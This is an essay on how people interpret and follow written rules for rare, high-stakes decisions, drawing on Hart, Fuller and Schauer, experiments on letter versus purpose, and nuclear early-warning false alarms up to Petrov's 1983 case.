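# Written Rules for Rare, High-Stakes Decisions: How People Follow Them and How Machines Can Be Made To

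## Rules for rare, extreme decisions, and what it means to follow them

Some written rules govern decisions that almost never arise and cannot be reversed, such as whether to go to war, launch a nuclear weapon, shut down a reactor or halt the development of an artificial intelligence model. The people who write these rules try to decide calmly, perhaps decades in advance, what someone else must do in a crisis. How well this works depends partly on engineering and psychology, and partly on an older question in the philosophy of law about what it means to follow a rule when doing what it says would not serve its purpose.

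One such rule is in Article I of the United States Constitution, which gives Congress the power "to declare War". The *letter* of a rule is the ordinary meaning of its words, which here concerns one formal act, the declaration. The *purpose* is the outcome its writers hoped to bring about or prevent; on the usual account, the framers did not want one person to be able to take the country to war. *Practice* is what the people under the rule do when it applies, and here it has differed from both the letter and the purpose. Since Congress declared war on Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania in June 1942, American forces have fought in Korea, in Vietnam and twice against Iraq without another declaration. Congress did vote to authorise force before each of the Iraq wars, which arguably serves the purpose without a formal declaration, but President Truman sent troops to Korea in 1950 without asking for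 any vote. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991) mentions the debate over whether the clause is obsolete in an age of nuclear weapons and satellites.

A rule for a rare, extreme decision is one that people seldom use and have little time to deliberate over, and where a mistake does severe or irreversible harm. Police officers, by contrast, apply speed limits all day, courts correct their errors, and a driver who thinks a ticket is unjust can argue about it for months. When nobody has used a rule for forty years, the person deciding has no settled cases to consult, and a mistake may leave no chance to use the rule again.

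### Words and purpose in the park

Legal philosophers mostly discuss these matters with more everyday examples. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers automobiles, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles or aeroplanes. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of standard instances, where its meaning is settled, and a penumbra of debatable cases. An official simply applies the rule to core cases, but someone has to choose how to treat the debatable ones, and will look to the rule's aim in doing so.

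Hart's opponents at the time were the legal realists, who doubted that rules decide cases at all, but the famous answer came from Lon Fuller, as Schauer recounts in a later essay on the example. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), Fuller asked what Hart would do if local patriots wanted to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is in perfect working order, so it is a vehicle in the ordinary sense of the word, but it makes no noise and poses no danger to strollers. Other citizens think it is an eyesore and invoke the "no vehicle" rule to keep it out, although ugliness may have had nothing to do with why the rule exists.

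Fuller concluded from the truck that we consult a rule's purpose even in easy cases, so quickly that we do not notice. Hart thought a car was an easy case because of what "vehicle" means, while Fuller thought it was easy because every plausible purpose gives the same answer. A noisy car has to stay out whether the park authorities wanted quiet or safety.

Fuller's other example is a statute that makes it a misdemeanour, with a five-dollar fine, to sleep in any railway station. One man is a passenger waiting for a late train at three in the morning, sitting upright and gently snoring. Another has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but an officer arrests him before he can fall asleep. Under the literal wording of the statute, only the passenger is guilty. Fuller asks whether a judge who frees the passenger and fines the other man has been unfaithful to the law, and he plainly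 thinks not.

A rule is *over-inclusive* when it covers cases that its purpose does not require, such as the dozing passenger or the memorial truck. It is *under-inclusive* when it misses cases that its purpose does require, such as the man with the pillow. One rule can easily be both. The course notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law* (2024) describe a mechanically minded judge who notices that every "vehicle" in past cases ran on land, had four wheels and could carry a person, and who therefore bans wheelchairs from the park and lets helicopters land there. The war clause is also under-inclusive, at least if one reads it narrowly, because a rule about declarations does not cover a war that nobody declares.

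Fuller's cases seem to show that ordinary meaning cannot settle everything in the core. They give weaker support to the idea that purpose can settle what remains. His own example offers two purposes for the park rule, quiet and safety, and a silent electric car would be acceptable under the first but not the second. His two men also differ. To free the passenger, a judge narrows the rule, but to fine the man with the pillow, the judge punishes someone for an act that the statute does not mention. Schauer observes that narrowing a rule seems to assert less authority than broadening it, though he adds that this depends on how much one fears officials who do too much compared with officials who do too little. Later experiments on the park rule have measured which way ordinary readers lean in such cases.

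Hart returned to the problem in *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he called a rule's uncertainty in borderline cases its "open texture". He attributed it to two handicaps of lawmakers. They do not know all the facts the future will bring, and their own aims are not fully definite until an unforeseen case forces a choice. Both handicaps are worse for rare decisions, because the people writing the rules have less experience of the situations they cover than the writers of a park rule have of parks.

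### Why obey a rule where it misfires?

If every rule gives the wrong result in some cases, an obvious remedy is to follow it only where it serves its purpose. Schauer's work is largely about what we would lose by doing so. He makes the argument at length in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) and more briefly in the article of the same year.

A rule, on his account, is a generalisation with a justification behind it. Lawmakers want responsible drivers, and they set the minimum driving age at sixteen because age goes with responsibility often enough to be useful. They know that some younger people would drive well and that some older ones drive badly. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign excludes a well-behaved guide dog but doesn't mention bears or pigs. Better drafting would catch some of these cases but not all, because even if a rule fits its justification perfectly today, a case may arise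 that its writers could not have imagined.

When a rule's wording does not fit its purpose, someone who acts on the purpose is using the rule as a rule of thumb. To follow a rule in Schauer's sense is to treat the wording itself as a reason to act, even where acting on it serves the purpose badly. He calls a generalisation treated this way "entrenched". Whether a sentence is a rule therefore depends on how a person treats it, so the same sentence in a handbook may be a rule for the trainee and a rule of thumb for the chief engineer. As DeCew points out in her review of the book, Schauer does not count over- and under-inclusive rules as defective.

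In an intermediate position, which he calls rule-sensitive particularism, the decision-maker looks for the best result in each case but counts the value of having a rule among the things to weigh. But the decision-maker also judges how much the rule is worth each time, and may decide it is worth nothing.

A *rule* differs from a *standard* in a similar way. A rule fixes the answer in advance, while a standard leaves it to judgement at the time. In Schauer's illustration, a police officer may ticket all drivers, and only drivers, who go faster than fifty-five miles an hour. She decides how fast a car was going, but not what speed is unlawful or which speeders deserve forgiveness. If she were told instead to "ensure safe driving", she would decide all three.

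Schauer's best case for preferring the first officer, even though she will sometimes ticket a perfectly safe driver, is closer to the extreme decisions. American law forbids the police to conduct electronic surveillance without a prior court order, except in certain emergencies, which he summarises as those involving national security or organised crime. In his example, an officer faces a case that involves neither. Without a wiretap, a man who will very probably commit dangerous crimes goes free, and the officer has good reason to think that this wiretap would not lead to any of the usual abuses of surveillance. Schauer grants that the wiretap may be the morally best choice, but he is still reluctant to let the officer go ahead, because the list of exceptions is closed and adding one would revise the rule.

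He has two reasons. The first is that officers who can set a rule aside whenever it looks silly will sometimes be wrong about what is silly, and those mistakes may outnumber the ones that come from plain obedience. The second is that a person may lack the authority to decide, even when they would get the answer right. For example, the Constitution sets a minimum age of thirty for senators. If Congress decided that thirty-five now better matched the framers' idea of maturity and applied the new figure, most people would object without asking whether Congress was right about maturity, because the decision does not belong to Congress.

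### Rarity, cost and haste

Rules also take effort to write, and a rule that people may never use looks like a poor investment. Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analysed the choice in economic terms. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts; a standard gets its content afterwards, when someone applies it to what a person has done. Rules therefore tend to cost more to create. Standards tend to cost more to use, both for people working out how to behave and for the official who judges them later. One can write the comparison as a formula:

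total cost = drafting cost + (number of uses × cost per use)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a detailed rule costs $100,000 to draft and $10 each time someone applies it, because applying it means checking a number. A standard costs $10,000 to draft and $200 each time, because people must gather facts and argue about them.

| | 10,000 uses | One use |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | $100,000 + $100,000 = $200,000 | $100,000 + $10 = $100,010 |
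| Standard | $10,000 + $2,000,000 = $2,010,000 | $10,000 + $200 = $10,200 |

The rule costs about ten times as much as the standard if it is used once, but only about a tenth as much if it is used 10,000 times. The two break even at roughly 474 uses, which is the extra $90,000 of drafting divided by the $190 that the rule saves each time. On cost alone, then, lawmakers should write a standard for a rare event, such as a sentence requiring people to act responsibly, and let whoever is there decide what that requires.

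A rule need not be detailed. Kaplow separates how simple a law is from when it gets its content, and a crude rule may take little more effort to write than a standard. But a crude rule will usually be more over- and under-inclusive than a detailed one, so it saves effort in drafting but leads to more mistakes.

The formula leaves out the harm from mistakes, which accounts for nearly all of the cost in extreme decisions. To illustrate his argument about error, Schauer compares a procedure that produces six mistakes in a thousand decisions with one that produces ten. Suppose that people who follow the rule make mistakes at the first rate and people who use the standard make them at the second. A single use then adds 0.006 times the harm of a mistake to the cost of the rule, and 0.010 times that harm to the cost of the standard. The rule becomes cheaper once a mistake costs more than about $22.5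 million. If there is only one chance in a hundred that the occasion will ever arise, the threshold rises to about $2.25 billion, which a war or a major reactor accident can easily exceed. Beyond that point, the cost of drafting hardly matters, and the choice depends on which error rate is lower.

Haste is a reason to expect fewer errors from a rule than from a standard, because applying a standard means weighing the considerations, which might take forty minutes when the person has four. Panic is another reason, since a frightened person can more easily check whether a condition holds than judge what would be best on the whole. A third is distrust of the decision-maker, as with the wiretap. People can also distrust themselves, and Schauer thinks it reasonable for a person to give up in advance the power to recalculate because she fears she will underestimate her own chance of error.

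The error rates in the example are invented, however, and nobody has been able to measure the real ones for a rare event. Drafters of a rule for a first-of-its-kind emergency have to generalise from imagination, without the millions of journeys that inform a speed limit, and their rule may be worse than the judgement of a frightened but informed person on the spot. Schauer says that whether rules do better than judgement depends on the institution, the country and the era, though not on the particular decision.

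High stakes can also make officials less likely to follow a rule. Schauer thinks American officials mostly treat legal rules as presumptions. They follow the rule after at most a quick look at other considerations, unless one of those overtly intrudes. Replying to the legal scholar Margaret Radin, he was inclined to agree that the value of having a rule prevails mainly when the stakes are small, the other considerations roughly balance, or the official already values the rule highly. Such a presumption would tend to give way in the high-stakes cases for which people write rules about war or reactors. This is the appeal of a *hard constraint*, a rule that people are never to weigh against other considerations.

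The writer of a hard constraint can reasonably want people to obey it every time, having compared the mistakes that strict obedience would cause with those that allowing exceptions would cause. The person facing the decision sees only one case and may believe, perhaps correctly, that the rule gives the wrong answer in it. Schauer accepts that authority looks different from these two positions. *The Deceptive Nature of Rules* goes further, arguing that rules work best when people believe they are "serious rules", which dictate what to do in every case their terms cover, and that this belief is not quite true.

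## How people read a rule when its words and its purpose disagree

Hart and Fuller disagreed partly about how people read rules, and experiments can settle some of that disagreement. Researchers usually tell participants what a rule says and why someone made it, then describe an act and ask whether the person broke the rule. They separately vary whether the act violates the rule's words and whether it defeats the rule's purpose, which gives four kinds of case.

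*Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (Georgetown Law, 2023) gives an example from one of these experiments. A zero-tolerance law meant to prevent accidents punishes any driver on whom a breathalyser detects a trace of alcohol.

| | Defeats the purpose | Does not defeat the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches the letter | A drunk driver | A driver who has used mouthwash containing alcohol |
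| Keeps to the letter | A driver who has taken ecstasy | A sober driver |

Only the driver who used mouthwash and the driver who took ecstasy help decide between Hart and Fuller, because letter and purpose give the same answer for the drunk driver and the sober driver. If only the words count, the mouthwash driver broke the law and the ecstasy driver did not, and if only the purpose counts, the answers are reversed. The rule is over-inclusive for the mouthwash driver and under-inclusive for the ecstasy driver.

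### Breaking a rule and deserving a ticket

In *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014) asked 81 adults online to imagine driving at either 57 or 87 miles an hour where the limit was 55, a case much like Schauer's speed limit. Three-quarters of the 57 mph group accepted that their speed was illegal, but none of them thought they should get a ticket. In the 87 mph group, 88% thought they should.

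To rule out the possibility that people simply forgive small breaches, Garcia and colleagues showed another 61 people a photograph of a car parked across a painted line, which the garage's rules forbade. About nine in ten called this illegal whichever way the car stuck out. When it stuck out towards a wall, 52% thought they deserved a ticket, compared with 97% when it blocked part of another space.

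In both of those studies the driver had broken the letter of the rule. A third study, with 60 people, compared the two conflict cases directly, using a rule that reserves parking spaces for cars with a disabled person's licence plate. One group imagined being disabled and borrowing a friend's car that had no such plate. The other imagined having the plate without being disabled. In the first group, 83% called their parking illegal and 57% thought they should get a ticket. In the second, the figures were 23% and 33%. Garcia and colleagues emphasise the 33%, because nobody in that group had broken the rule as written. Support for a ticket was still higher when the letter was broken than when the purpose was, but a gap of that size would turn up by chance about six times in a hundred (p = .06).

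People keep fairly close to a rule's wording when asked what is illegal, but much less close when asked what should happen to the person involved. Someone who has to act on a rule faces both questions at once. So an operator can sincerely agree that a limit has a fixed value and still see no reason to act on a reading just above it.

### Which way ordinary readers lean

*An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida, 2020) uses three of the philosophers' examples in its experiments: the park, the railway station and the restaurant that bans dogs. In one experiment, 200 volunteers judged four rules, including Fuller's ban on sleeping at the station. They called an act a violation about 62% of the time when it broke only the rule's wording, and about 22% of the time when it went against only the rule's purpose. The odds of calling it a violation were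 5.6 times higher in the first case. About half the volunteers had some legal training, and the pattern held among them too.

This result seems to support Hart, but 38% of the answers excused someone who had broken the letter of the rule, so many readers do interpret rules the way Fuller said they do. Readers also seem more willing to narrow a rule than to stretch it, since only 22% of answers extended the rule to an act its words did not cover. That fits Schauer's view that narrowing is the more modest step.

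A study by Struchiner and colleagues complicates the result. They gave 364 people similar cases and asked some of them only whether the person had broken the rule, and others also whether the person was morally to blame. Among those asked both questions, breaches of the letter scored 4.58 on a seven-point scale and breaches of the purpose 3.45. Without the blame question, the scores were nearly the same, at 3.46 and 3.54. The researchers think that people who have already recorded their moral view take the other question to be about the rule's words. If so, much of the apparent literalism depends on what else people are asked. A form with separate boxes for "is the limit exceeded?" and "is this dangerous?" might then get a more literal answer to the first, though these studies didn't test such a form.

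The cases so far were clear. For 24 borderline cases, such as a driver who dictates a text message by voice under a law against texting at the wheel, separate groups of participants rated whether the rule's wording covered the act, how much the person was to blame, and whether the person had violated the rule. Ratings of violation correlated about as strongly with blame (r = .61) as with the wording (r = .55). Hart could accept this, since such cases lie in his penumbra. It is more of a problem for people who write rules for unprecedented events, where borderline cases are likely to be common.

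### Purpose, or the reader's own morals?

In another of these studies, participants considered a guide dog and a dog that sat in a handbag and passed for a toy. They rated both dogs almost equally unlikely to bother anyone, but 90% said the handbag dog's owner had broken the restaurant's rule, and only 48% said the guide dog's owner had. Sympathy for the blind customer probably explains the gap. The rule's wording and stated purpose don't explain it, because both animals are dogs and neither causes a nuisance.

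*Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, 2023) tested this suspicion in six studies with 2,473 participants. The first study gave 127 law students in Ireland rules with either a decent purpose or a wicked one. One rule limited a nuclear power plant's control room to trained personnel, either to prevent accidents or to hide inhumane research on radiation. In both versions, someone enters the control room who complies with the rule's wording but defeats its purpose. In the decent version this is a research assistant who has completed the training but forgotten it, and in the wicked version it is a human rights activist who has completed the training.

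Across the four rules in the study, defeating a decent purpose raised the violation rating by about two points on a seven-point scale. Defeating a wicked purpose raised it by about a third of a point, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Breaking the letter of the rule raised the rating substantially whether the purpose was decent or wicked. So the students gave weight to the lawmaker's purpose when they approved of it and otherwise relied on the words.

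A reader's opinion of the person also matters. In the second study, which used 168 students, the owner of a well-behaved guide dog was either kind to it or carried it in an uncomfortable carrier after an operation. The restaurant's ban has nothing to do with cruelty to dogs, but averaged over four such rules, the rating for breaking only the letter of the rule rose from 2.60 to 4.37 when the person had behaved badly in some unrelated way. Participants might have been using the only question available to express disapproval, so Flanagan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 213 online workers and asked about blame separately. The rating still rose, but only from 4.06 to 4.74.

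People who read a rule for its purpose can therefore reach different results. Two officials who both sincerely claim to follow the purpose may disagree because one of them dislikes that purpose, or dislikes the person asking for an exception.

### Why having to agree favours the words

The largest of these projects, *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues, 2022), had 5,794 participants in total. Its survey experiment, which included the breathalyser rule, covered 15 countries, and participants generally gave a rule's wording more weight than its purpose. This preference varied a good deal between countries because moral judgements of the act affected answers more in some than in others. Legal experts were more literal than laypeople and more inclined to set aside their moral view of the act. A comparison of experts with laypeople cannot show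 whether law schools teach this approach or attract people who already think that way.

The project also included a game in which two players each judged whether someone had broken a rule. They could not communicate and had an incentive to give the same answer. This made them read the rule more literally. Hannikainen and colleagues attribute the result to the literal meaning being a focal point, an answer that each player can expect the other to find. For example, a player who thinks the driver who took ecstasy deserves punishment may not know whether the other player agrees, but does know that the other player has read the word "alcohol".

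A little arithmetic shows how much this can matter. If each of two people independently answers "yes" with probability p, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Suppose, with invented figures, that two officers judge an emergency by the purpose of their rule, and each has a 70% chance of concluding that they should act. They agree 58% of the time. If they go by the wording instead, and each has a 95% chance of reading it in the ordinary way, they agree about 90% of the time. On this account, two officers who must agree within minutes should go by the wording, even if each privately doubts that it suits the case.

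But when a rule's wording requires the wrong act, officers who follow the wording will nearly always agree on that act. Following the wording also improves agreement only when officers have different views of the purpose. Two people with the same training, who would each reach the same conclusion about the purpose 95% of the time, gain nothing in agreement by switching to the words. The case for following the wording is therefore strongest where the people who must agree come from different organisations or countries.

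People may also hold to a rule's words because they suspect the motives of anyone who asks for an exception. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* models people deciding whether to contribute to a common good, when contributing is sometimes unusually burdensome and only the person concerned knows when. A flexible rule excuses people in real hardship, but opportunists can claim hardship too. A rigid rule removes the excuse but sometimes demands a contribution whose burden outweighs its benefit. This is a mathematical result, not an observation of readers, but the same suspicion could arise between two officers when one proposes an exception that suits him.

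### Why haste favours the purpose

Someone acting in an emergency is also in a hurry, and haste has the opposite effect. In their fourth study, Flanagan and colleagues showed 359 online workers short cases about rules such as "no shoes in the house". One group had to answer within four seconds. The other had to wait at least fifteen seconds, saw the case again, and explained its answers in writing. The table shows the share who called each act a violation, with the earlier result for comparison.

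| | Breach of the letter only | Breach of the purpose only |
|---|---|---|
| Struchiner and colleagues, ordinary survey | 62% | 22% |
| Flanagan and colleagues, after a delay | 67% | 26% |
| Flanagan and colleagues, within four seconds | 52% | 43% |

Haste shrank the gap between the two kinds of breach from 41 percentage points to 9. It made no real difference where letter and purpose agreed, so the hurried participants were not just guessing. Breaching the letter multiplied the odds of a "yes" by about 68 in the delayed group and by about 22 in the hurried one. A sixth study, with 1,204 people, found the same effect of haste.

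I don't think time explains all of this. The delayed group could reread the exact words while the hurried group had to remember them, and writing an explanation probably makes people more careful about wording. This is fairly good news for a designer, who can easily keep a rule's text in front of the person applying it, even when nobody can give that person more time.

People also give more weight to a rule's purpose when that purpose is obvious. In the fifth study, 404 people judged rules whose purpose was either easy to guess (no shoes, to keep the floor clean) or hard to guess (no shoes, to reduce noise). They leaned clearly towards the letter when the purpose was obscure and slightly towards the purpose when it was obvious. It made no difference whether the person in the story knew the purpose. In the sixth study, even hurried readers kept to the letter when the purpose was obscure. In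 a crisis, people may therefore read a limit more literally if only a few engineers could explain it than if everyone could see its purpose.

The need to agree should make the two officers read the rule more literally and haste should make them read it less so, but none of these experiments combined the two. My guess is that the need to agree matters more if the officers really have minutes, because even the "delayed" participants had to wait only fifteen seconds before answering. However, fear and a dozen other tasks could use up those minutes. Real officers can also usually talk, unlike the players in the game, so one could persuade the other of a reading that neither would have expected from a stranger.

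### From shoes to reactors

Most of the rules in these experiments concern dogs, shoes, phones and parking. Flanagan and colleagues list low stakes and artificial cases as limits of their work, and suggest that people may depart from a rule's wording more often when its purpose seems more morally important. If so, the figures above understate how readily people would depart from the wording of a rule about a reactor or a war.

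A little evidence comes from a graver case. Garcia and colleagues showed 46 adults a news report about a homeowner in Georgia who shot dead a 72-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease, and who might have had a defence under the state's "stand-your-ground" law. Among the 40 whose answers they analysed, those who thought the shooting violated the law's intention also blamed the homeowner more (r = .60). The correlation does not show which judgement came first. Some participants may have decided that he was to blame before they decided that the law was never meant for him.

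The participants in all these studies were volunteers, online workers, students and lawyers, so the results do not show how pilots or reactor operators would answer after years of drills. If training in procedures has the same effect as training in law, they should read rules more literally than the public does. But they also understand the reasons for their rules better than the public does, and people read a rule less literally when its purpose is obvious.

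The participants only judged an act, usually someone else's, and faced no consequences if they judged badly. An operator has to choose the act, and may lose a job or a life over it. The researchers also told participants the facts, such as that the driver had used mouthwash. In an emergency, much of the difficulty lies in working out which situation one is in.

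## Deciding that the rule's condition has been met

An officer whose screen shows two hundred incoming missiles has to decide whether they are real before following any rule about what to do next.

A rule's *trigger* is the condition that calls for the action the rule prescribes. People can rarely observe it directly, so an instrument measures something related to it, a person or a computer compares the measurement with a threshold, and someone with authority declares that the condition holds. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators who had investigated a series of false alarms, describes these steps for a nuclear attack. Satellites measured the heat of burning rocket motors, and the system compared it with the heat of earlier Soviet missiles. Officers at four command posts then conferred, and the commander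 of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, judged whether North America faced a threat. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), people still interpret what the software in American systems detects.

A trigger can refer to the condition itself ("when the country is under attack") or only to a measurement ("upon any indication of attack"). An officer can check for an indication by looking at a screen, but a broken computer can display one when there is no attack.

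### Where to set the threshold

A *false alarm* means acting when the condition is absent, and a *miss* means failing to act when it is present. A more sensitive system produces fewer misses but more false alarms. How sensitive it should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Let p be the probability that the condition is real, L_false the loss from a false alarm and L_miss the loss from a miss. Acting is a mistake only if the condition is absent, so the expected loss from acting is (1 − p) × L_false. The expected loss from waiting is p × L_miss. Acting is the better choice when

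p × L_miss > (1 − p) × L_false

which rearranges to

p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

Suppose, with invented figures, that sending bomber crews to their aircraft on a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, and leaving them in barracks during a real attack does 10,000. The crews should go as soon as the chance of an attack passes about 1 in 10,000. The threshold for launching missiles is much higher, at 50% if a mistaken launch is as bad as failing to answer a real attack, and 90% if it is nine times as bad.

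A warning can therefore justify starting engines but fall far short of justifying a launch, so a sensible procedure has several thresholds. The American procedure had three kinds of conference call. Duty officers held a "missile display conference" to look at odd data. A "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to help the forces survive. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president, but nobody had called one by October 1980.

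### Why most warnings of a rare event are false

The formula needs a value for p, and people tend to guess it badly when the event is rare. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attack comes on one day in a million, and that a sensor detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. In a million days, the sensor will give about one correct warning and about 1,000 false ones, so the chance that a given warning is correct is about 1 in 1,000.

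A second sensor helps a great deal if the two are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. Both would then give a false alarm on the same day only about once in a million days, which is as rare as an attack. The table shows how much this benefit depends on independence.

| What the sensors show | Days per million with an attack | Days per million without one | Chance that the attack is real |
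|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor warns | 0.99 | 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Two independent sensors warn | 0.98 | 1 | about 1 in 2 |
| Both warn, and 1% of each one's false alarms come from a shared fault | 0.98 | 11 | about 1 in 12 |
| Both warn, and 10% come from a shared fault | 0.98 | 101 | about 1 in 100 |
| One warns and an independent one does not | 0.01 | 999 | about 1 in 100,000 |

If all the false alarms come from a shared fault, the second sensor adds almost nothing and the chance goes back to about 1 in 1,000.

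Designers try to make sensors independent by having them detect different things. The American system used infrared satellites, which detect a missile's exhaust, and ground radars, which track the missile itself. Hart and Goldwater call this "dual phenomenology" and describe it as a fundamental feature of the design. Something that causes a false reading on a radar is unlikely to cause one on an infrared satellite at the same moment. But if both send their data through one computer, a fault in that computer can affect the data from both.

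The real system raised alarms far more often than once in a thousand days. Hart and Goldwater count 3,703 routine missile display conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980, and another 147 about possible threats to North America, or roughly one possible threat every four days. Four alarms reached a threat assessment conference. A falling rocket body caused one, and faults in NORAD's computers caused two. The fourth followed a launch of four Soviet missiles, which turned out to be troop training. The sensors had correctly detected that launch, but the officers still had to decide whether it was an attack.

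### The moon over Greenland, 1960

The American early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, reached its first operational stage on 1 October 1960. Four days later, the radar picked up echoes from the rising moon, and NORAD received an alarm at level five, the highest level at the time. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) tells the popular version of the story, in which the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty. Such a figure need not mean that an attack is 99.9% likely. For example, the invented sensor above is right on 99.9% of quiet days, but only one in a thousand of its warnings is real.

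The official Air Force history, Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, gives a calmer account. The system was supposed to predict where incoming missiles would land, but it made no such predictions after the alarm, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. The moon also took twenty minutes to climb from the lower radar beam to the upper one, whereas planners expected a missile's whole flight to last 33 to 46 minutes.

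Ray does not give the written instructions for a level-five alarm, so we can't easily tell whether the staff followed them or used their own judgement. The tracking radars planned for Thule to weed out false alarms were not ready, because a budget limit had postponed them. Contractors finished the first only in July 1961. Engineers later modified the system to keep the moon's echo out of the computer.

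### A simulated attack, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that this seemed to be more than a local glitch because the warning appeared in more than one place. But all the screens were showing the same faulty data, so their agreement was not independent evidence of an attack. The pattern was convincing because someone had designed it to resemble one.

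*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary, reports that software simulating an attack, which NORAD was using to test its computers, somehow reached the live display. The Union of Concerned Scientists repeats the usual story that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, which is a distortion according to the collection. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. His staff had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, and their superiors had refused for lack of funds.

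Officers convened a threat assessment conference, and the forces took the kind of protective steps such a conference is meant to direct. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Bomber crews boarded their aircraft. After about six minutes the satellites had still not confirmed any missiles, and the alarm ended. The following month, NORAD officers told Senator Hart that almost from the start they had thought the warning was very probably false. They had an interest in saying so, but the satellite check supports their account.

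Robert Gates, a former White House aide, recalls in his memoirs what Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, told him about a telephone call at three in the morning. The caller reported 250 missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when a cross-check stopped him, because other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), the nuclear-forces researcher Pavel Podvig connects it with a later alarm that began at about 2:25 a.m. Washington time.

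### A faulty chip, 1980

That later alarm came on 3 June 1980. The duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews at any indication of missile attack. The instructions were meant to get aircraft ready to escape before missiles landed, but as written, they applied whenever something appeared on a screen.

The screen first showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. According to Hart and Goldwater, staff called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, though Podvig finds no other account of this call. In less than two minutes the duty officer had sent the crews to their aircraft to start the engines. In a memorandum to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (US Department of Defense, 1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained that the command took these steps even when it knew the data were ambiguous, so that its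 aircraft would survive.

With the invented figures above, a single warning means a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack, well above the 1 in 10,000 threshold for alerting the crews. If an independent sensor that should have detected the missiles shows nothing, the chance drops to 1 in 100,000, and the crews can stay where they are. So even someone very worried about missing a real attack could have waited after calling NORAD, but the rule did not include an instruction to wait.

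The screen cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed aboard. Then the screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes into the alarm, a screen at the Pentagon showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and it later showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed. Within minutes all four command posts had concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks.

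Even so, the Pentagon's duty officer called a missile display conference and then raised it to a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater say he did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous. He points out that none of the official reports discusses why the officers could not have ended the incident much earlier, or why they needed a threat assessment conference to end it. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off in response to the conference. According to Hart and Goldwater, it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. The alarm lasted 33 minutes.

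A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false warnings. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route, so its staff could not see what the other posts were seeing.

On 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, it recurred. Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft a second time and kept them on alert for 13 minutes after the missile display conference had ended. Hart and Goldwater defend the alerts as prudent, since starting engines commits nobody to an attack. Podvig accepts that the step was reversible but finds the second alert hard to justify, because by then everyone knew the system was producing errors. That knowledge should have lowered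 p. The loss from a false alarm may also have been larger than the fuel and sleep it used up. When reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and begin their own, one official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

Hart and Goldwater insist that the United States was never close to starting a nuclear war, but GAO, the audit agency of Congress, testified in 1985 that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be right, because going on alert too early is still far from launching.

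### What Petrov's orders required

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The system reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. Petrov concluded that the alarm was false. He later told the Associated Press that he had been only half sure (*Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50*, Los Angeles Times, 2015).

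Sources disagree about whether he broke his orders:

| Source | What his orders required | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) | Report apparent launches | He disobeyed by not reporting them |
| Los Angeles Times | Decide whether the attack was real | He did his job |
| PIR Center, a Russian research institute | Report the alarm and leave the analysis to a higher centre | His opinion went beyond his duties and could not have affected a launch |

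Petrov himself favoured the middle version, at least when he spoke to *TIME* in 2015. In an article that the AI Incident Database reprints, he called the talk of heroism nonsense and said he was just doing his job.

The BBC's version is the hardest to accept. Petrov told the Russian news agency TASS that he rang his command after two minutes and said the computer had failed, so he did report the alarm, as a false one. Podvig, interviewed in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), says that launch alerts went up the chain of command automatically, which means Petrov could not have kept this one to himself.

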